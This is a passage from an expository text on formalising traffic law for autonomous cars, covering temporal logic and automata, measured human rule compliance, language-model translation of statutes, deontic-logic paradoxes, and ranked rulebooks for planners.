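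This objection is largely correct. For any LTL formula about drives of finite length, there is a finite automaton, a state machine that reads the trace one scene at a time and accepts exactly the drives that satisfy the formula. It can handle time limits by counting readings. Automata can also express some requirements that LTL can't, such as that something must hold at every second reading, whatever happens in between. Designers can instead put the memory inside a condition such as "has stopped at this line", which Maierhofer and colleagues, in the intersection study, call a workaround. It allows Prakken to do without a systematic account of time, but another component then has to keep track of what has happened.

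Software can build the automaton from the formula. Esterle and colleagues use a program called Spot for this, and the resulting automata check recorded drives. Each state represents what the car still has to do. For "do not enter until the red car has gone", there are three states:

- waiting, which is where the automaton starts;
- satisfied, which it reaches when the red car goes;
- violated, which it reaches if the car enters first.

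An automaton can grow quickly when a formula contains several such requirements. Suppose the car must wait for ten other road users, who may go in any order. The formula has ten short parts, but a single automaton needs a separate state for each possible set of road users who have gone. That makes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states, plus one for a violation, and each additional road user roughly doubles the total. In the worst case, the number of states grows even faster.

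A car that only monitors its own driving can avoid the growth in states by running ten three-state automata side by side. The growth matters more for proving that a planner always obeys all the rules, because the proof may have to cover every combination of states. As with priorities, the richer language is useful mainly because it is concise, since people can read and correct ten short requirements more easily than a diagram with a thousand states.

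The two approaches also work well together. *Towards a Digital Highway Code using Formal Modelling and Verification* (2022) proposes turning traffic rules into behaviour diagrams and then into timed automata, which are state machines with clocks. Running several automata in parallel could reveal conflicts between rules.

Neither approach helps when a rule depends on the future. In the interstate study, a car must not move into the rightmost lane if a vehicle ahead on the slip road will eventually join the motorway. A program checking a recording can look ahead to see whether the vehicle joined, but a car on the road has to predict it.

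### Exceptions in layers

Temporal logic has no built-in notion of an exception or a priority, so designers have to write both into the formulas. Manas and Paschke, in *Legal Compliance Checking of Autonomous Driving with Formalized Traffic Rule Exceptions*, start with a rule for red lights and add a layer for emergency vehicles:

```
always ( at a junction, and the light is red
         => ( stopped before the line )
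            or ( priority vehicle behind, and crossing the line ))
```

Without the second layer, a car that moved out of an ambulance's way would fail the check. With it, the car passes. But "or" only makes crossing acceptable. A car that stays put and blocks the ambulance still satisfies the first half, even though Manas and Paschke count this as a violation in their tests. To make crossing a duty, the formula needs separate conditions:

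```
always ( red light, and no priority vehicle behind  =>  stop before the line )
always ( red light, and priority vehicle behind     =>  cross the line )
```

A third layer might forbid crossing while a pedestrian is in the way. Each layer changes the conditions of the ones beneath it, as in the compiled version of the Dutch rules.

Manas and Paschke tested two kinds of exception, each on a pair of scenarios they had partly edited by hand. Checking one rule took about 2.7 seconds on average, and a car at 50 km/h travels more than 37 metres in that time. They suggest running the exception checks only when something triggers them, such as a priority vehicle or a pedestrian.

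### How often people break the formalised rules

Researchers have formalised a fair amount of German traffic law in this way. Westhofen and colleagues, in the volume edited by Borges and colleagues, produced the largest set of these formalised rules. They identified over 160 rules relevant to motorway driving and formalised 111, using a simple logic of durations for the temporal terms. Only 62% of the 111 are complete. The rest depend on terms the researchers could not fully define, about half of which are vague legal concepts.

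Smaller sets have the advantage that researchers have checked them against human driving. Maierhofer and colleagues tested eight of the interstate study's nine rules on more than 2,500 vehicles, mostly from highD, a collection of drone recordings of German motorways.

| Rule | Vehicles that obeyed it |
|---|---|
| Keep a safe distance | 62.9% |
| Keep to the speed limit | 77.9% |
| Do not brake hard without reason | 94.9% |
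| Do not drive faster than traffic on the left | 99.2% |
| Do not impede traffic | 99.8% |
| All eight rules | 36.6% |

The other three rules concern stopping, U-turns and reversing, and leaving a lane free for emergency vehicles in a traffic jam. No vehicle broke them, but the recordings contained no situations that tested them.

If the violations had been independent, about 46% of vehicles would have obeyed all the rules. The actual figure is lower because different drivers tended to break different rules, probably because a driver stuck close behind another car has little chance to speed.

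The distance rule was also lenient. It assumes a reaction time of 0.3 seconds and nearly equal braking. When both cars are travelling at 72 km/h, it requires a gap of only 7 metres, compared with 56.5 metres in the earlier RSS example. More than a third of the vehicles still broke the rule at some point in recordings that lasted several seconds each.

The intersection study has five rules, and its data on human drivers comes from drone recordings of two German junctions with traffic signs. Almost all of these drivers gave way correctly. About 90% obeyed the stop-sign rule, but this overstates compliance, because most vehicles never passed the stop sign and so could not break the rule. Most of those that broke it rolled through slowly or stopped on or just past the line. Among simulated vehicles behaving randomly, 18% broke the traffic-light rule.

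Esterle and colleagues checked recordings of merging traffic in Germany and China against six rules. Drivers were too close to the vehicle ahead about 8% of the time in the German recording and 4% in the Chinese one. In both, roughly one lane change in four left too little room for the vehicle behind. About 1% of German drivers and just over 2% of Chinese drivers broke the zipper rule, which requires cars from two lanes to take turns where one lane ends.

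The zipper rule also conflicts with the right of way that traffic on the main carriageway has over merging traffic. Esterle and colleagues point out that the German code never makes the zipper rule an exception. Temporal logic can express both rules precisely, but lawmakers still have to decide which one prevails.

Nearly two-thirds of the motorway drivers broke at least one of the eight rules, so Urmson's point about imitating human drivers applies well beyond stop signs.

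### Translation by language models

Writing these formulas by hand is slow, so researchers have used language models to do it. *Large Language Models and Their Applications in Roadway Safety and Mobility Enhancement* (2025) describes an early system, TR2MTL, which used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to translate German traffic law and the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic into MTL. *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation* (2026) translates traffic rules into Prolog instead.

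*NeuroSTAR* (Saha, Woodlief and colleagues, 2026) translates Virginia's driving law into formulas. Its system runs two language models at two settings each to produce four candidate formulas. It converts the candidates into automata and searches for short traces that some accept and others reject. A language model judges whether each trace complies with the law, and the models use the verdicts to revise their formulas. The cycle repeats until the candidates agree or are close enough.

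Real law was much harder to translate into formulas than the usual test sentences. All four first attempts were equivalent for 86.7% of the instructions in a benchmark of robot instructions averaging nine words, but for only 25% of the sections of Virginia law, which average 273 words. The finished system got 12.2% of the formulas for the robot instructions wrong, or 3.6% after Saha and colleagues removed or reworded ambiguous sentences.

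Saha and colleagues had no correct formulas to compare with for the Virginia law, so they took the shortest trace that violated each formula and had people judge whether it also violated the law. It did for 89 of 106 sections (83.9%). But a formula can pass this test and still be wrong, because the test checks only one violation and would not reveal unlawful driving that the formula permits.

The formula that Saha and colleagues present as their main example has exactly this problem. The law requires drivers to pull over for an approaching emergency vehicle as quickly as traffic permits, and to stay there until it has passed, unless an officer directs otherwise. In simplified form, the generated formula is:

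```
always ( emergency vehicle approaching, and no officer directing traffic
         => eventually ( stopped at the side,
                         and staying there until it has passed
                         or an officer directs traffic ))
```

"Eventually" has no deadline, so a driver could ignore the ambulance, let it squeeze past, and still satisfy the formula by stopping at the side of the road ten minutes later. The "until" part would be satisfied at once because the ambulance has already passed. A time limit would fix this, but the system's version of LTL has none, and the law doesn't give a number of seconds.

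Saha and colleagues identify missing vocabulary as the most common problem. Another language model had prepared a list of 352 basic statements for use in the formulas, such as "the car is on the shoulder". Virginia's law on aggressive driving covers several kinds of behaviour, including speeding and following too closely, but the system reduced it to "always (not driving aggressively)". This matches the law but does not specify anything a car can measure.

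## Obligations, violations and what is owed afterwards

People often break traffic rules, as the German recordings show, and breaking one usually creates new duties. Drivers must not hit anyone, but a driver who does must stop and help. The duty to stop and help is a contrary-to-duty obligation, meaning one that applies because somebody has violated another. Robotaxis face such duties too, and in 2023 a Cruise car in San Francisco handled one badly when it pulled over after a collision while a pedestrian was trapped underneath it.

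### Why "ought" is not "always"

*Algorithmic Ethics*, in which Colin Shea-Blymyer and Houssam Abbas formalise the duties of self-driving cars, explains why the "always" of temporal logic is a poor substitute for "ought". In temporal logic, "always p" implies that p is true now. If the duty to stay in lane means "always, the car is in its lane", it follows that the car is in its lane, and likewise that every other obligation is fulfilled. Adding the fact that a car has left its lane produces a contradiction, and in classical logic anything follows from a contradiction. One could then derive both that a car that has wrongly left its lane ought to return and that it ought to speed up.

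This objection applies to reasoning from a formula, not to checking a drive against one. The researchers who studied German traffic treated a false formula as a violation, not a contradiction. In a dissertation on reinforcement learning and norms, Neufeld also finds linear temporal logic limited for reasoning about norms, but offers a way to turn the constraints of certain normative systems into temporal formulas. This approach resembles Prakken's proposal for priorities, in which people reason in a richer language and the car follows a simpler one.

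Deontic logic adds an operator for obligation, written O, where O(p) means that p ought to be the case. Shea-Blymyer (2021), in *Deontic Logic for Normative Autonomous Systems*, credits the philosopher Georg von Wright with establishing deontic logic as a formal logic in 1951. In standard deontic logic, which grew out of his work, O(p) is true if p holds in every ideal world, meaning every world where everyone meets every obligation. The actual world need not be ideal, so a car can have a duty and violate it without contradiction.

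Two principles of standard deontic logic cause most of the trouble:

- Axiom K: if O(if p, then q) and O(p), then O(q).
- Axiom D: O(p) and O(not p) are never both true.

### Two duties that contradict each other

Suppose the car behind the stalled van has an ambulance behind it, and nobody has ranked R1 and R2. Let *c* mean that the car crosses the line. R1 gives O(not c) and R2 gives O(c). Axiom D rules out this combination, so the rules are inconsistent and any statement follows from them.

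Dropping axiom D removes the inconsistency, but the result is no better:

```
1.  O(c)               R2
2.  O(not c)           R1
3.  O(c and not c)     from 1 and 2
4.  O(q), for any q    from 3, since a contradiction implies everything
```

No possible world contains a car that both crosses and doesn't cross, so there are no ideal worlds left. Every statement is then trivially true in all ideal worlds, which means the car now ought to cross, stay where it is and reverse into the ambulance.

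*Differentiable Modal Logic for Multi-Agent Diagnosis, Orchestration and Communication* (2026) applies axiom D to a pedestrian crossing with a traffic light. A model learns which moves are permitted from compliant drivers and one written rule, which forbids being on the crossing at the same time as a pedestrian. Axiom D guarantees that at least one move is always permitted. Where the rule forbids entering, waiting is the only move left, so the model classifies it as permitted without any examples of waiting. The method works at the crossing because waiting breaks no rule. Behind the van, waiting breaks R2, so a move can be permitted only by overriding a duty.

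Standard deontic logic therefore handles unranked conflicts worse than the simpler systems do. A plain rule list returns two incompatible instructions and a defeasible logic returns neither, but both leave the car's other duties intact.

### Crossing the line and signalling

Contrary-to-duty obligations cause a contradiction even when the duties seem compatible. Suppose the ambulance has gone and there is no officer, so the car ought to wait behind the van. If it waits, it ought not to signal, because that would mislead the drivers behind it. If it pulls out, it ought to signal. In fact, it pulls out. Few drivers would find these four statements confusing.

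With *s* for "the car signals", the natural translation is:

```
1.  O(not c)                     the car ought not to cross
2.  O(if not c, then not s)      it ought to be that if it does
                                 not cross, it does not signal
3.  if c, then O(s)              if it crosses, it ought to signal
4.  c                            it crosses
5.  O(not s)                     from 1 and 2, by axiom K
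6.  O(s)                         from 3 and 4
7.  contradiction                from 5 and 6, by axiom D
```

In 1963, the philosopher Roderick Chisholm published the original puzzle about a man who ought to help his neighbours and tell them he is coming. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* derives the same contradiction in another example, concluding that somebody both ought to apologise and ought not to.

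Lines 5 and 6 rest on different kinds of inference, which *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP* (2025) calls deontic and factual detachment. Deontic detachment derives a duty from another duty, assuming the car will do as it should, while factual detachment derives a duty from what the car actually does. Each is reasonable on its own. A planner needs deontic detachment to prepare for lawful driving and factual detachment to recover from a violation.

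Rewriting the statements doesn't help much. If line 2 becomes "if not c, then O(not s)", the contradiction disappears, but the new line follows trivially from line 4, which makes its condition false. If line 3 becomes "O(if c, then s)", it follows from line 1, because the car never crosses in an ideal world. "O(if c, then drive at the oncoming traffic)" follows from line 1 for the same reason. With this version of line 3, nothing requires a car that has actually crossed to signal.

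Conditional obligation solves the problem with a new operator, O(s / c), which means that the car ought to signal given that it crosses. This is true if the car signals in the best of the futures where it crosses. The car does signal in those futures, but in the best futures overall it waits without signalling. These claims are compatible, and O(s) no longer follows from O(s / c) and the fact that the car crosses.

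The drawback is that factual detachment no longer works automatically, although a car that is crossing still needs to know what to do. The passage of time mostly solves this problem. Once the car is committed to crossing and only the signal is still undecided, every remaining future includes crossing, so the conditional duty becomes an ordinary one.

### The same duties as a rule list

The paradox causes few problems for if-then rules. Software that applies a rule list checks each rule against what the car is actually doing. When the car crosses, "do not cross" and "if crossing, signal" apply, but "if not crossing, do not signal" doesn't. The car has broken the first rule but can still obey the second. Software that checks possible manoeuvres in advance also gets sensible results.

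| Manoeuvre | Rules broken |
|---|---|
| Wait, no signal | none |
| Wait and signal | "if not crossing, do not signal" |
| Cross and signal | "do not cross" |
| Cross, no signal | "do not cross" and "if crossing, signal" |

It is best for the car to wait and not signal, but if it is going to cross, it is better to signal. Contrary-to-duty obligations are therefore a strong argument against standard deontic logic but only a weak argument that plain conditionals cannot represent how norms interact. The list of rules does not account for how serious each violation is, so a needless signal and an illegal crossing each count as one broken rule, even though crossing is worse.

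### Duty as what every optimal action guarantees

*Algorithmic Ethics* uses a more elaborate system, the philosopher John Horty's dominance act utilitarianism, which distinguishes four claims that are easy to confuse. A car *will* change lanes if it does so for any reason, including a patch of ice. It *can* change lanes if it has the ability. It *sees to it that* it changes lanes if its own action ensures the change. It *ought to* change lanes if it has a duty to, whether or not it does.

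The system represents time as a branching tree, in which each complete branch is one possible course of events. The main definitions are:

- An action is the set of branches that remain possible after the car takes it. Several usually remain, because other road users also make choices.
- The car sees to it that A if A is true on every branch its action leaves open. Doing so *deliberately* also requires that A is false on some branch available at the start, so nobody deliberately sees to it that the sun rises.
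- Every branch has a value. One action dominates another if it is at least as good whatever the other road users do, and better in at least one case.
- An action is optimal if no other action dominates it.
- The car ought to see to it that A if every optimal action guarantees A. It is permitted to see to it that A if it has no duty to ensure the opposite.

Shea-Blymyer illustrates these definitions with holiday cottages that ought to have no fence but, if they have one, ought to have a white one. The values are 9 for no fence, 8 for a white fence and 7 for a fence of another colour. A similar tree for the van, with made-up values, also includes the choice of an oncoming driver:

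```
                          oncoming driver    oncoming driver
                          slows down         keeps going
behind the van
 |-- wait, no signal           9                  9
 |-- wait and signal           8                  8
 |-- cross and signal          7                  4
 |-- cross, no signal          6                  1
```

Waiting without a signal dominates every other option, so the car ought not to cross and ought not to signal. Given that it crosses, only the last two rows count, and signalling is better in both columns, so the car ought to signal.

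Now suppose the ambulance returns and the value of crossing successfully with a signal rises from 7 to 10. If the oncoming driver slows down, crossing is better than waiting (10 against 9). If the driver keeps going, waiting is better (9 against 4). Neither action dominates the other, so both are optimal. The only thing both guarantee is that the car signals if and only if it crosses. This is the car's only duty about crossing or signalling, and the logic doesn't determine whether it should make way for the ambulance.

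This remains true even if 99% of drivers slow down, because dominance ignores probability. A later version of the logic, expected act utilitarianism, compares average values instead. If the driver slows with probability *p*, crossing is worth 10*p* + 4(1 − *p*) = 4 + 6*p*. The car ought to cross when this exceeds 9, which happens when *p* is more than 5/6.

*From Actions to Obligations* (Cignarale, 2026) also derives duties from expected value, in a different logic that includes what agents know. One of its examples is the Miners' Puzzle. Ten miners are together in one of two shafts, the rescuers don't know which, and floodwater is coming. Blocking the right shaft saves all ten, blocking the wrong one saves none, and blocking neither saves nine. No option dominates another, so dominance gives no duty to choose any of them. If the shafts are equally likely, blocking either one saves an expected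 five miners and blocking neither saves nine, so the rescuers ought to block neither.

Dominance act utilitarianism avoids the explosion of duties in standard deontic logic, but only by making norm conflicts impossible to state. The car could have both a duty to cross and a duty to stay only if every optimal action did both. No action can do both, and a finite set of choices always includes at least one optimal action, so the car cannot have both duties. Shea-Blymyer acknowledges that the logic cannot effectively express true dilemmas or duties nobody can fulfil. In the stalled-van example, a designer would have to resolve the conflict between R1 and R2 while choosing the values, before the logic could derive anything.

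### Deriving the duty to get back in lane

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2020), in *A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety*, give a driving example of a duty that follows a violation. A car can stay behind a slower vehicle or overtake it through the oncoming lane. Every future in which it stays behind has a higher value than every future in which it overtakes, so it ought to stay. If it pulls out anyway, the best remaining futures are those in which it returns to its lane within two time steps, so it then has a duty to do that. They argue that temporal logic alone cannot generate this second duty, and that a person would have to write a rule such as "if there is oncoming traffic, change lanes".

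But a person also has to rank the futures. If the designer had ranked staying in the oncoming lane highest, the same logic would have produced a duty to stay there. The advantage is that one ranking can produce duties for many situations, including some for which nobody wrote a rule.

Deriving a car's obligations from its optimal actions can also produce duties that nobody intended. The car ought to do whatever those actions guarantee, even if the designer didn't consider it when choosing the values. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas note that a limit on the motor's energy consumption would count as an obligation if every optimal future satisfied it. An auditor would still have to separate the car's legal duties from such by-products.

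### Does RSS permit a car to cause other people's crashes?

The most striking result in *Algorithmic Ethics* concerns RSS, which makes a car responsible only for potential crashes between itself and another road user. But a driver who keeps braking may make the driver behind brake too, and a third driver may then run into the second. A sudden move across two lanes may startle somebody into hitting a neighbour. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas call this facilitating an accident, and argue as follows:

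1. A car facilitates a crash between two others if it deliberately sees to it that the crash happens.
2. It refrains from facilitating the crash if it deliberately sees to it that it does not do this.
3. RSS allows a car to refrain from refraining.
4. Refraining from refraining is the same as doing.
5. RSS therefore allows a car to facilitate the crash.

The fourth step is a theorem of Horty's logic and follows from the definitions, though it sounds like wordplay. The problems are in steps 1 and 3.

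A car sees to it that a crash happens only if there is a crash on every branch that its action leaves open. Suppose car A brakes, car B brakes behind it, and car C hits B only if C was following too closely. On one branch C has left enough room and there is no crash, so A has not seen to it that B and C crash. The formula for facilitating the crash is also false, although in ordinary language A may well have facilitated it.

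In such a case, failing to refrain also differs from refraining from refraining. Refraining deliberately requires a choice, and if nothing A can do would guarantee the crash, A has no choice about whether it "sees to" the crash. A then neither refrains nor refrains from refraining. The theorem still holds but no longer applies to the braking example.

Step 3 derives a permission from the absence of a rule. RSS imposes no duty to avoid facilitating other people's crashes, and in this logic a car is permitted to do anything it has no duty to avoid, so the conclusion follows without the theorem about refraining. RSS also has no rule about red lights, so by the same reasoning it permits a car to run one at an empty junction. A safety model that covers only part of driving will permit many things that traffic law forbids.

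RSS still has a gap. Its goal of a car that never causes an accident seems to cover more than the car's own collisions. But Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also want a model that developers can verify efficiently, and they warn about "butterfly effects", in which a seemingly innocent action leads to an accident much later. A general duty to avoid facilitating crashes would make verification harder, because the car would have to predict how other drivers react to one another. A narrower rule is easier to add, such as the German rule against braking hard without reason, which is already written as a conditional and deals with much of the braking example.

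### Small changes in wording

It is easy to misstate a duty when formalising the other RSS rules. RSS requires drivers to give right of way and not take it. *Algorithmic Ethics* first translates this as a duty not to proceed unless everyone else has given way. The car can meet this duty in two ways: either it doesn't proceed, or everyone else gives way. If the car skids and can't avoid proceeding, only the second option is left, so the car would have a duty to make everyone else give way.

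The replacement rule is "if the car has not been granted right of way, it does not proceed", together with a group duty to give somebody right of way. But the new rule still amounts to an either-or statement, that the car has been granted right of way or does not proceed. When the car is skidding and cannot stop, the same theorem turns this rule into a duty for the car to get itself granted right of way. An exception for cars that cannot stop would be more useful, and a plain conditional could express it.

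Shea-Blymyer and Abbas also changed their reading of the RSS guidance that a merging car should not have to wait forever for a perfect gap. In 2020 they treated it as an obligation not to wait, but in 2021 they treated it as a permission to merge assertively, which a cautious car cannot violate. The second reading fits the guidance better, but either formula would pass a syntax check.

### When duties carry over

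Someone who ought to visit a sick relative today or tomorrow, and doesn't go today, ought to go tomorrow. *Algorithmic Ethics* shows that duties often don't carry over like this in dominance act utilitarianism.

| The car ought to | What it does now | Does the duty carry over? |
|---|---|---|
| ensure A at the next step | acts optimally | yes |
| ensure A at the next step | acts suboptimally | not always |
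| ensure A eventually | acts optimally, and A is impossible for now | yes |
| ensure A eventually | does not ensure it, though it still could at the next step | not always |
| ensure A now or B next | rules out A, but acts optimally | yes, it ought to ensure B |
| ensure A now or B next | rules out A and acts suboptimally, though it could still ensure B | only if the values make B part of every optimal action |

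A car's duties reliably carry over as long as it has acted optimally and so has violated nothing. After a violation, its duties depend entirely on the values of the futures that remain.

This is probably right for driving. Under the Virginia law on emergency vehicles, a driver who misses the first chance to pull over should take the next one, but has no reason to pull over once the ambulance has passed. A general principle that duties persist after a violation would wrongly require the driver to pull over even then. But the logic doesn't settle most of what a car must do after a violation, so designers will have to decide that themselves.

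### Checking the duties of a motorway controller

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas also built a program that determines whether a controller has a given duty. The controller is a state machine with a numerical weight on each transition, and a function such as a discounted sum combines the weights into the value of a whole drive. The program calculates the best and worst values that can follow each available action and discards any action whose best value is below another action's worst. An existing model checker then tests whether every remaining action guarantees the required outcome. The program does not check whether the controller fulfils its duties.

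A published controller for entering and leaving a motorway passed three basic checks: the car can get onto the motorway, can reach the exit lane within four steps, and has at least one future without a collision. However, the car has a duty to avoid collisions only in a state where it has abandoned the manoeuvre and cannot be hit. In any other state, another driver might crash into it, so none of its actions guarantees safety, and in the logic used for these checks nobody has a duty to ensure what they cannot guarantee. Even a duty to avoid collisions *given that none occurs* failed the check.

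The researchers then changed the model so that a collision happened only if the car refused to yield and another car drove aggressively. They ran it with two sets of weights and checked the car's duties and permissions as it merged.

| While merging | Original | Modified | Modified, new weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to avoid a collision at the next step | no | yes | no |
| Permission to merge assertively | yes | no | yes |
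| Permission to merge aggressively | no | no | yes |

The original controller is permitted to merge assertively, but only for a trivial reason that doesn't depend on the weights. In the modified version, refusing to yield is an optimal action under the new weights. The car gains both permissions but loses its duty to avoid an immediate collision.

Another choice of weights made courteous cruising the only optimal action. As a side effect, the car lost its permission to leave the motorway early, which an ambulance might need it to do. A designer looking only at the weights could easily miss either change. The best practical reason to use the method is that it exposes such changes by translating numbers into statements that a lawyer or regulator can dispute.

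In the worst case, the computation needed for the check doubles with each symbol added to the formula. For conditional duties, it also grows exponentially with the number of steps the condition covers. With three possible transitions from each state, a condition covering four steps multiplies part of the work by 3⁴ = 81, and one covering ten steps multiplies it by 59,049.

The program can also miss duties because it compares only the extreme values of each action. Suppose the car behind the van is already crossing and only has to decide whether to signal. In the first tree, signalling leads to a value between 4 and 7, and not signalling leads to a value between 1 and 6. These ranges overlap, so the program would keep both actions and find no duty to signal, even though signalling is better whatever the oncoming driver does.

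### Where the values come from

A designer who uses this logic writes down values instead of duties, and needs some basis for choosing those values. Gerdes and Thornton's weighted costs raise the same problem. The logic makes the consequences of the weights easier to see, but cannot justify the weights.

The follow-up work accepts part of this objection. *Generating Deontic Obligations From Utility-Maximizing Systems* (2022) argues that anyone who chooses a reward function for a learning system implicitly builds ethical and social values into it. It proposes a probabilistic deontic logic to make those values explicit. Scheutz and Little instead have a system learn from expert demonstrations which actions are obligatory or permitted in which states. For driving, this would raise Urmson's worry about imitation again.

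*Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Makarova and Abbas, 2025) separates the system's mission from its norms. A reward function describes the mission, such as getting from A to B quickly. A person writes the norm as a formula with a probability, such as "with probability at least 0.85, reach the goal without entering the hazard". The algorithm starts with a policy that satisfies the formula and changes one action at a time, keeping a change only if the policy still satisfies the formula.

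Makarova and Abbas also identify a circularity in deriving duties from values. It may be impossible to build up the value of a whole drive from rewards for single steps. In that case, somebody needs a criterion for which drives deserve high values, and that criterion has to be a logical description of good driving. But with such a description, the values seem unnecessary. They concede that this goes against the basic premise of the logic, that obligations come from utilities. Their own method begins with a written norm, as a rule list does.

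The experiments used two small models, with four and six states, and neither represented a car. The algorithm is guaranteed only to find a policy that no single permitted change would improve. In one test on the larger model, it stopped at a policy worth 26.03 when the best available was worth 78.71. Random exploration helped, but in a harder test, even with the most successful setting, the algorithm found the best policy in only 42 of 100 runs.

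Makarova and Abbas write that they are "not (yet) concerned with normative conflicts". Their algorithm must start from a policy that satisfies the norm, and no policy would satisfy a norm that combined R1 and R2 for the car behind the van.

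## Ranking rules and measuring how badly each is broken

When R1 and R2 both apply to the car behind the stalled van, a planner that searches only for lawful manoeuvres finds none. A planner with a rulebook instead scores how badly each manoeuvre violates each rule, and a ranking of the rules determines which violations matter most. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues describe this method in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* and used it in the cars they were developing at nuTonomy, owned by the car-parts supplier Aptiv.

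### Scores in place of verdicts

A rule in a rulebook is a function that gives each outcome a score of zero or more. Zero means full compliance, and a higher score means a worse violation. An outcome includes the movements of the car and everyone else on the road. Rules can also measure things that no law requires, such as comfort or the length of the route.

The scoring function has to be chosen carefully. Censi and colleagues give three ways to score violations of a 45 km/h speed limit: whether the car ever exceeded it, how long it did so, and that time multiplied by the highest excess speed. The drives in this table are made up.

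| Drive | Ever over the limit | Seconds over | Seconds × highest excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 46 km/h for 10 s | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 90 km/h for 5 s | 1 | 5 | 225 |
| 46 km/h for 9 s, then 90 km/h for 1 s | 1 | 10 | 450 |

Under the yes-or-no version, a car that has to exceed the limit gets no better score for exceeding it by less. Counting only the seconds over the limit rates driving at 90 km/h better than driving at 46. Multiplying by the highest excess corrects that, but treats one fast second as if it had lasted the whole time over the limit. Adding up the excess second by second would give the three drives 10, 225 and 54, which is closer to how most people would judge them.

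For collisions with people, Censi and colleagues suggest measuring the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies. By this measure, braking makes the violation less severe even when the car cannot avoid hitting someone.

For any two rules, one may outrank the other, they may have equal rank, or they may be unranked relative to each other. Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if every rule on which x does worse is outranked by a rule on which x does better. In symbols, for every rule r with r(x) > r(y), there must be a higher-ranked rule r′ with r′(x) < r′(y). Censi and colleagues prove that this comparison is transitive, so a planner cannot rank outcome A above B, B above C and C above A.

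The scores let the planner compare manoeuvres that break the same rule, which the earlier ranking of R1 to R4 could not do. Suppose R2 outranks R1, R2's score measures how long the car delays the ambulance, and R1's score measures how far and how long the car is over the line. Among manoeuvres that delay the ambulance equally, the planner picks the one that intrudes least on the oncoming lane, so it prefers crossing the line by 20 centimetres to driving on the wrong side for 200 metres.

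### Four ways past an obstacle

Censi and colleagues illustrate the comparison with a car that has an obstacle ahead and four possible paths, scored on four rules.

| Path | Blockage | Lane keeping | Clearance | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a: blocked by the obstacle | 1 | 0 | 1 | shortest |
| b: squeezes past inside the lane | 0 | 0 | 1 | second shortest |
| c: leaves the lane to pass | 0 | 1 | 0 | second longest |
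| d: leaves the lane on a longer path | 0 | 1 | 0 | longest |

Blockage is the most important rule and path length the least important. Lane keeping and clearance are in between, and neither outranks the other. Path a is the worst because it does worse than the others on blockage, which outranks its advantages in lane keeping and length. Path c beats d because it is shorter and otherwise equal. Paths b and c are incomparable because b does worse on clearance and c does worse on lane keeping.

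Ranking those two rules settles the choice:

| Ranking | Paths from best to worst |
|---|---|
| clearance above lane keeping | c, d, b, a |
| lane keeping above clearance | b, c, d, a |

The researchers also ran both rankings on nuTonomy's test platform, a Renault Zoe, and measured violations of the clearance rule by how far the car fell short of the required gap. When clearance ranked above lane keeping, the planned path crossed the lane boundary to give a stationary vehicle enough room. Under the reverse ranking, the path stayed in the lane and passed too close to the vehicle.

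Leaving two rules unranked is less of a problem in a rulebook than in a defeasible logic, which draws no conclusion from an unresolved conflict. The incomplete rulebook still eliminates a and d. Censi and colleagues see the remaining freedom as an advantage because a regulator can leave details to the manufacturer.

A list of if-then rules with yes-or-no conditions could reproduce the choice among four fixed paths. On a real road, the best path shifts continuously with the position of everything around the car, so such a list could only approximate it. A list with finer conditions would come closer but be longer, so the difference is again largely one of length. But whoever wrote the list would have to compare the possible paths to find the best one for each entry.

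### A crash the car cannot avoid

In another experiment, the researchers gave the planner false information that two vehicles had suddenly appeared about 12 metres ahead, one in the car's lane and one in the opposite lane. Both were moving towards the car at 1 m/s. The car was travelling at 9.5 m/s and could brake at no more than 3.5 m/s².

Stopping from that speed takes 9.5²/(2 × 3.5) ≈ 12.9 metres, so the car would have hit even a stationary vehicle. It also takes about 2.7 seconds, and the approaching vehicles would cover another 2.7 metres in that time. A car that braked in a straight line would still be travelling at roughly 4 m/s when it hit.

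The researchers scored a collision by the car's expected speed at impact. When one rule covered all collisions, the planner steered the car away from a vehicle driving against the traffic in its lane and hit the vehicle in the opposite lane, because the longer path left more room to brake. The researchers then split the rule in two and ranked avoiding collisions that would be the car's fault above avoiding collisions caused by others. Hitting the wrong-way vehicle would not be the car's fault, so the planner kept the car in its lane, even though the impact would be faster.

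Censi and colleagues write that this example fully captures Mobileye's RSS. That seems too strong, because much of RSS consists of the distances and duties that establish who is at fault, which must be known before the rulebook can be used to score the collision. The ranking also does not limit what the car may give up to avoid blame. Under the same two rules, a planner would choose a high-speed crash caused by someone else over a gentle bump that was the car's own fault.

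### Completing a rulebook in steps

The software in nuTonomy's cars used about 15 rules in a relatively limited operating area. Censi and colleagues estimate that complete coverage of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including rare cases such as not scaring farm animals. Two hundred rules form 19,900 pairs, so designers need a way to build the ranking gradually. The paper defines three operations for this:

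- **Priority refinement** ranks rules that had no ranking, as with clearance and lane keeping.
- **Rule aggregation** merges rules of equal rank into one score, for example by adding them with weights. In a test near a junction, the researchers merged a penalty for changing lanes too late with a penalty for turning sharply, and the planned path depended on the weight they gave to turning.
- **Rule augmentation** adds a new rule below all the existing ones.

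Censi and colleagues prove that if the original rulebook ranks one outcome as better than another, that outcome remains better after any of these operations. A regulator could therefore publish a short rulebook, and manufacturers could complete it without overriding the regulator's choices.

The guarantee holds only if new rules go at the bottom of the ranking, but new laws often belong higher up. The rule about emergency radio orders in the earlier example would go at the top, where it could reverse any existing preference. Developers would then have to recheck the car's behaviour.

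### Small breaches of important rules

When one rule strictly outranks another, no improvement on the lower rule can make up for the slightest loss on the higher one. With R2 above R1, the planner would save the ambulance a tenth of a second even if that meant driving 200 metres on the wrong side of the road instead of crossing the line by 20 centimetres.

Helou, Dusi and colleagues (2021), in *The Reasonable Crowd*, tested a strict ranking against people's judgements. They showed 65 annotators with North American driving experience pairs of simulated drives through the same situation, and asked which was more reasonable. Experts who had not seen these answers wrote a rulebook with 14 rules. In one pair, the car passed much too close to a vehicle on its right in one drive and strayed slightly onto the wrong side of the road in the other. The experts had ranked the rule about staying on the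 correct side of the road higher, so the close pass was better under their rulebook, but none of the 14 annotators who saw this pair agreed.

But the rulebook did fairly well across 1,682 pairs. The table shows how often each model matched the annotators' combined preference. Every model except the rulebook was trained on the annotators' answers.

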